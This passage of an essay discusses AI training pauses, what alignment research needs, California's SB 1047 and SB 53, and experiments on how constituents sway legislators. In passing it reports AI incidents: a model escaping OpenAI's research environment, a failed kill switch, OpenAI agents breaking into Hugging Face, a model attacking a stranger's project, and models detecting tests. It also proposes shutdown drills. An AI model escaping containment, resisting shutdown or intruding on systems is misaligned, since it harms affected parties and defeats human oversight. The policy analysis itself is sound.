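All these figures depend on a forecast of extremely fast progress, and each median has wide uncertainty. They also aren't independent, because both groups of authors used the same model. But the point about research continuing doesn't depend on the forecast. A campaigner who asks a company to "pause training" should say whether that includes the experiments that improve the next training run.

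The estimate also measures only how long dangerous capabilities are delayed. Anthropic could gain much more than three days' worth of alignment progress from the delay if it fixes a training fault before the run starts instead of trying to correct the finished model.

### The argument for slowing down

The case that a pause helps alignment has three premises:

1. Alignment research needs calendar time, which extra staff and money cannot fully replace.
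2. A pause provides that time.
3. Developers will use the time for alignment.

The premise about calendar time is the most secure, because many experiments have to happen in order. Researchers train a model, find a fault, change the training, and train again to see whether the fault has gone. METR expects a full investigation of one serious incident to take weeks or months, and hiring twice as many investigators would not halve that. AI systems can shorten some of these steps, but Carlsmith points out that the systems need time too.

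Some researchers object that time is useless without the newest models, since the most important faults may appear only in more capable systems. Amodei thinks this was a good reason not to pause in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying the alignment of those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". That seems right. Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's project after saying that the attack would do harm, and researchers can start working out why without a more capable model.

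The objection does show that the details of a pause matter. OpenAI stopped evaluating its most capable models as well as training them, so for eleven days its researchers presumably learned less about the models they most needed to understand. It may have had no safe alternative while the containment was broken. Anthropic's 14-day wait meets the objection because it bars only the use of the new model for capabilities research. This gives alignment researchers a small head start, since they can work with the model for two weeks before anyone uses it to build a successor.

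How much time alignment needs is much less clear. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. On either view, Anthropic's six-week delay is far too short to solve the general problem, though it makes sense as preparation for one model.

### Rivals and stockpiled chips

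The premise that a pause provides time is weaker, because one company's pause doesn't bind the others. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", since American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that Anthropic will probably have less than a month of lead to spend on alignment. If so, a pause longer than that lead would leave another company's model at the frontier, perhaps with worse alignment.

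If Anthropic pauses to secure its weights and improve its training before it builds its next model, a competitor's progress doesn't undo that work. But a pause by one company does very little to give everyone more time before superintelligence.

The second purpose therefore needs a rule for the whole industry. Amodei wants the United States to legislate and to seek coordination with China, but he calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland wants the United States to pause research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without falling behind. This plan addresses the worry about rivals better than an indefinite unilateral halt, but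 it depends on American politicians being able to judge how far ahead the country is.

A coordinated pause relies on each side being able to check the other. In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on agreements about intermediate-range nuclear missiles, and said that companies would need a credible way to show they had slowed. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* described the proposal as lacking specifics. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he didn't think it was a genuine call to slow down.

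Another objection is that companies accumulate computing power during a pause. They keep installing chips they have already ordered, so they can train a much larger model as soon as the pause ends. Progress would then come in one jump, giving researchers less chance to learn from intermediate models. Josh You estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute grows fourfold a year. If its computing power grew at the same rate, a training run delayed by six weeks could use about 17% more compute, and one delayed by a year could use four times as much.

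The extra 17% is a minor problem after a six-week delay. The increase after a year could be a serious one, but a pause can include rules for how it ends. A regulator could limit how much larger each new training run may be than the last, so that companies could not use all the new chips at once. Companies could also use the freed chips for alignment research during the pause. OpenAI's superalignment team had researchers but too little compute, and a pause in frontier training is a good opportunity to correct that kind of shortage. Non-experts could ask a company that pauses what share of the freed chips went to alignment research.

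### Will developers use the time for alignment?

OpenAI's record gives some reason for doubt. The first item on its 18 August list of work to accompany the slowdown was securing its research environments. About a month later, a model escaped from one of them. The work may have been unfinished, or it may have missed the gap the model used. Either way, OpenAI had ended the August pause without solving the problem.

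Outsiders have even less evidence for judging Anthropic's delay. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, which is better than a fixed date, but the company decides what would satisfy it. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would spend the six weeks on their post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose a deception like that. An employee may try, but would have trouble showing that Anthropic had presented a normal gap between training runs as a sacrifice.

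Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also wanted companies to use the time for serious preventative controls. Anthropic could meet both requests fairly easily. It could publish the alignment and security tests it wants to pass before training begins, then let METR's embedded team confirm the results. METR could also check how many of the people who moved are still doing safety work in March.

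### Three different demands

People who ask for AI development to stop may want quite different things, and the differences affect how much the demand helps alignment research.

Some people want a ban that takes effect without waiting for anything to go wrong. The best-known example is the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that could be lifted once there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably, along with strong public support. The proposed ban is therefore conditional, although people sometimes describe it as unconditional. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute similarly propose that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict large training runs and dangerous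 research until development can proceed without catastrophic risk.

Such a ban can start without an alignment test, and a truly permanent one would never require one. These proposals do require alignment evidence before the ban can end, and they would give researchers far more time than any company has offered. But the statement doesn't specify which experiments would settle the question or who would judge them. It would help alignment researchers more if its supporters also asked for research funding and a body to assess the research.

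A conditional halt begins when a developer measures a specific failure. Anthropic had a commitment to pause of this general kind until February 2026, when it dropped it. A version that a legislator could use might read:

> If a frontier model fails an alignment test that the regulator has named in advance, the developer must, within 24 hours, stop training it and stop using it to develop other models. Researchers may continue to study the model in containment. The developer may resume once an outside evaluator confirms that the developer has found and corrected the cause.

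This demand depends most directly on alignment evidence. Someone has to build a credible test before the halt can start and explain the failure before it can end. The developer has a strong commercial reason to pay for that explanation. The sentence about continued study matters too, because researchers couldn't find the cause if the halt denied them access to the failed model.

The drawback of blocking models that reach a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety is that current tests miss a lot, particularly when a model detects signs that it is being tested. Lifland doubts the whole approach and would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research. A cap works even if nobody can measure alignment, which is an advantage today, but for the same reason it gives companies no new motive to measure it.

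A waiting period could combine the two. Amodei's proposed law would let an agency extend the 60 to 90 days substantially. If the agency based extensions on alignment results, every model would face a minimum delay, and a model with bad or ambiguous results would face a longer one. Häggström would still consider this too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver needs to stop, not just slow down. Stopping is right if nobody can tell where the edge is. Better alignment tests would help show where it is, but current tests can't do so reliably.

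The most modest demand is that developers be able to stop. *Pacing the Frontier* calls for the tools to slow automated AI development across the industry if governments decide to. Within a company, the demand means being able to halt a training run or a group of agents quickly. The failed kill switch in September shows that this ability can't be taken for granted, and a federal emergency order would achieve little at a company that couldn't carry it out.

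A company doesn't need alignment evidence to be able to stop, so demanding this ability creates little need for more of that evidence. But it is the easiest of these demands to check. OpenAI has given a figure of 35 seconds, which a regulator could test with unannounced drills. The drills should include agents instructed to keep running if they can, because a switch that works on a cooperative model may fail on one that urgently needs to be stopped.

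## Whether demands are heard: from the SB 1047 veto to the laws of 2026

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to switch off their models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Within two years, California, New York and Illinois had all enacted frontier AI laws, and OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory rules. People who wanted regulation got some of what they had asked for, but it is harder to establish how much their demands contributed.

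### What SB 1047 asked for and what survived

SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Brice (2024), in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, describes an intense lobbying campaign by the technology industry to defeat it. An earlier version would have created a new department to enforce the rules, but legislators replaced it with a board before the bill reached the governor, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

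Newsom objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that it applied regardless of whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

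A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also applies only to the largest models. It is very different from what SB 1047 would have become if rewritten to satisfy his veto message. SB 53 fits his request for rules based on evidence somewhat better, since it makes companies publish information. The biggest changes were to what the state could require of developers. The table compares SB 1047's requirements, partly as described in Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), with California law after September 2026.

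| SB 1047 | California law now |
|---|---|
| Developers run safety tests | Developers describe their approach and summarise their results, but choose the tests |
| Developers send safety plans to the Attorney General | Developers publish a safety framework |
| The Attorney General can hold a developer liable for harm or an imminent threat | The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each breach of SB 53 |
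| Developers can switch off models they control | No such requirement |
| A state board oversees frontier models | No such board, but a state agency will designate private verifiers |

The last row comes from SB 813, which Newsom signed in September 2026 along with AB 1405, the bill on auditors. IAPP reports that the final version of SB 813 has the Government Operations Agency designate verifiers instead of the Attorney General, with a deadline of 1 January 2028. The same agency must set up a register of AI auditors by 2029.

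### Which pressures are on record

According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026), OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, while Anthropic endorsed it. Advocacy groups were pushing as well. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), three of the vetoed bill's supporters, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, had promised to keep working on legislation. This is all consistent with a law passing in a weaker form, but we can't tell from it which group's efforts made the difference, or whether Newsom would have signed a stronger bill.

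New York and Illinois then built on California's model. New York shortened the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours, and Illinois added independent audits. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's policy chief Lehane (2026) calls this process "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws until they amount to a national standard that Congress can adopt. He warns against letting the laws diverge and notes that legislators often add provisions to win votes, though a campaigner might see those additions as the most valuable part of a bill.

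By 9 September 2026, OpenAI wanted Congress to pass mandatory rules before it adjourned. Lehane also endorsed four California bills, including SB 813 and AB 1405, and wrote that the company had reconsidered some of them because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. That may be the reason, but after the Hugging Face breach the company could also expect new rules and had reason to want a say in them. The legislature had already passed the four bills, so the endorsements can't have affected its votes.

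The clearest reported link between an event and a bill comes from the Senate talks on AI safety. According to IAPP, anonymous sources with knowledge of the talks told Semafor that the main motive for the bill was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving AI could end in human extinction. Senators had other reasons to act, including the Hugging Face breach. Voters may have mattered too. Representative Bill Foster said AI was consistently one of the top issues people raised with him at home, if not the top one. But that is his impression rather than a poll, and he was arguing for a new House committee on AI.

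### What happens when constituents call

Field experiments can separate cause from coincidence because researchers randomly choose which legislators hear from the public. Daniel Bergan and Rick Cole ran one in Michigan in 2011, during a campaign for a law requiring schools to have anti-bullying policies. They assigned each legislator to receive either no calls or about 22, 33 or 65. A consulting firm phoned constituents, described the bill and connected those who were willing to their legislator's office.

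Bergan (2015) found that Michigan legislators assigned to receive calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. More calls had no detectably larger effect, perhaps because state legislators hear from so few people about most bills that a handful of calls is enough. But the experiment split only 148 legislators into four groups, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

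Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in 2008. They sent a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted. A later reanalysis assumed that legislators had passed the information on to like-minded colleagues, and put the total effect at nearly twice the original estimate. Coppock (2016), in *Information Spillovers*, withdrew that conclusion after finding a coding error in the reanalysis, which did not affect the original result.

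The New Mexico result suggests that a group with money for a survey should ask about a specific provision and report the answers by district. In districts where voters oppose the provision, though, the results could lead their legislators to vote against it.

### Donors get better meetings

A third experiment tested who gets to speak to people with influence. Kalla and Broockman, in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, worked with CREDO Action, a liberal group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group emailed 191 congressional offices, asking each to meet about a dozen of its local members. All of these members had donated to political campaigns, but only a random third of the emails called them "local campaign donors". The rest called them "local constituents". The table shows how often offices offered a meeting with someone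 at or above each level of seniority.

| Most senior person offered | "Constituents" (127 offices) | "Donors" (64 offices) |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Legislative assistant, district director or above | 30.7% | 37.5% |
| Anyone | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Donors were about five times as likely to get a chief of staff or the member in person. This happened in eight offices for donors and three for the other group, so the exact ratio is very uncertain, but a gap this large would rarely arise by chance. The differences in the last two rows could easily be due to chance.

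The experiment doesn't show that better access changed policy. Only nine of the legislators, the same share of each group, cosponsored the bill during the study, and the bill never came to a vote. The table is mildly encouraging for people without money to give. After one or two emails requesting a meeting, nearly a third of the offices that heard only from "constituents" offered a meeting with someone who works on policy or runs the district office.

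### How far this carries over to AI

Anti-bullying policy had little press coverage and no settled party positions in Michigan, and Bergan expects calls to matter less on prominent or polarised issues. SB 1047 was prominent, and the industry fought it hard. But most clauses of a prominent bill can still get little attention. Few legislators are likely to have a fixed view on whether an incident report should be required when a model deceives nobody, so a few informed constituents might well have some influence on such details.

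The Michigan and New Mexico experiments measured votes, but an AI bill's value to alignment researchers often depends on its wording. A caller may persuade a legislator to vote for an audit bill that requires only a compliance audit. The experiments also tested legislators, whereas it was the governor who vetoed SB 1047. We can't assume that 22 calls would have the same effect on a governor, or on a member of Congress, who represents far more people than a state legislator does.

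There is also evidence that good information doesn't persuade legislators when it comes from an advocate. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures, and found no significant effect from lobbying. In one experiment, a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues briefed legislators on some bills, and a legislative staffer gave the same kind of briefing on other bills. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills the campaigner covered, 26.7% of those the staffer covered, and 16.3% of those with no briefing. Much of the staffer's advantage came from chance differences in the bills, and adjusting for these reduced it to about four percentage points.

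The other three experiments are weaker evidence. They counted legislators' tweets in support of education funding, and hardly any legislators posted one. In two of the three, the lobbyist also asked the comparison group to tweet, so those two tested only whether adding a research summary helped.

### Arriving with a bill already written

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, went further than most by drafting the law it wanted. It unveiled its model bill, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, on 29 April 2025, according to *Jason Green-Lowe*, the group's page about its executive director. The bill covered data-centre monitoring, third-party safety evaluations and changes to liability law. Knowing that support for such a large bill would take time to build, the group also offered Congress a set of smaller "shovel-ready" proposals, which it describes in *CAIP work*.

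Ready-made text gives a busy office something to edit and makes advocates settle details that a slogan leaves open. Green-Lowe said the group held more than 400 meetings with congressional offices, but he was appealing for donations at the time. Like the experiment on donors, a count of meetings measures access rather than influence.

The Center for AI Policy stopped most of its work in June 2025, less than two months after unveiling the bill, because it had run out of money. To restart, it needed about $150,000 a month for at least six months. When the Hugging Face breach made Congress much more interested in AI safety a year later, most of the people who could have explained the bill had lost their jobs. The group kept a small reserve to review federal bills confidentially for congressional offices. That may have been a good choice, since such work is closer to the trusted staffer's role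 in Camp and colleagues' experiment than to the campaigner's.

### Do large companies want rules that hurt smaller rivals?

Critics suspect that OpenAI supports regulation because it can afford to comply and its smaller competitors can't. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* argues that a well-resourced frontier developer already does everything on OpenAI's list, while a smaller one would have to build a department to do it. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such costs could form a regulatory "moat" around established companies. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2025, when it wanted fewer state rules. It wrote to Newsom that large firms could absorb the costs of compliance but "early-stage teams often cannot".

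Lehane replies that the federal duties should apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier, and not to startups, small developers or researchers working well below it. If the law is written that way, it answers most of the charge. Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year and the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. A startup below that threshold pays nothing, a company just above it pays 1% of its revenue, and one with $10 billion pays 0.05%. The burden would be heaviest for a company that has just grown large enough to challenge the leaders, though 1% is unlikely to stop it. Kimura's worry about smaller companies depends on the rules eventually reaching them, so people who share it have reason to check who could lower the threshold later.

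A rule that its sponsor already follows can still be useful. It stops the sponsor from abandoning the practice when competition gets harder, and it binds rivals that never adopted the practice. But a legislator should ask what the sponsor would have to change. Writing OpenAI's alignment-evaluation gate into law, for example, would commit the company to a practice it can now drop.

Industry money also goes into elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It campaigns against state AI rules and has pledged $5 million in Florida's race for governor, according to The Next Web. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Brockman is spending his own money, and OpenAI has endorsed state bills. But a legislator deciding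 whether to support a bill may worry more about the committee's advertising than about a company's blog post, so a public endorsement doesn't mean the industry has stopped resisting.

### What to put in a message

A useful message names the bill or provision, states the change the writer wants, and explains why it matters. A Californian could write this to their Assembly member about AB 1, the bill to strengthen SB 53:

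> I live in your district. Please make sure AB 1 requires AI developers to tell the state within 72 hours when a model gains unauthorised access to a computer system, even if nobody was hurt. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and a state official concluded that the law did not require a report. Will you support this change?

The bill number lets the office pass the message to whoever is handling AB 1. The 72-hour duty is specific enough for a staff member to compare with the current draft, and the example shows what the existing law missed. The writer can check the answer to the question at the end against the member's later vote. In *Contacting your legislator?*, Bergan advises people to cite their sources, so the writer should attach a news report or the investigators' findings.

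Before sending the message, the writer should read the latest version of the bill, since legislators may already have added the duty or removed a related one. Once the bill reaches the governor, its wording can no longer be changed, so the message should go to the governor and ask for a signature or a veto.
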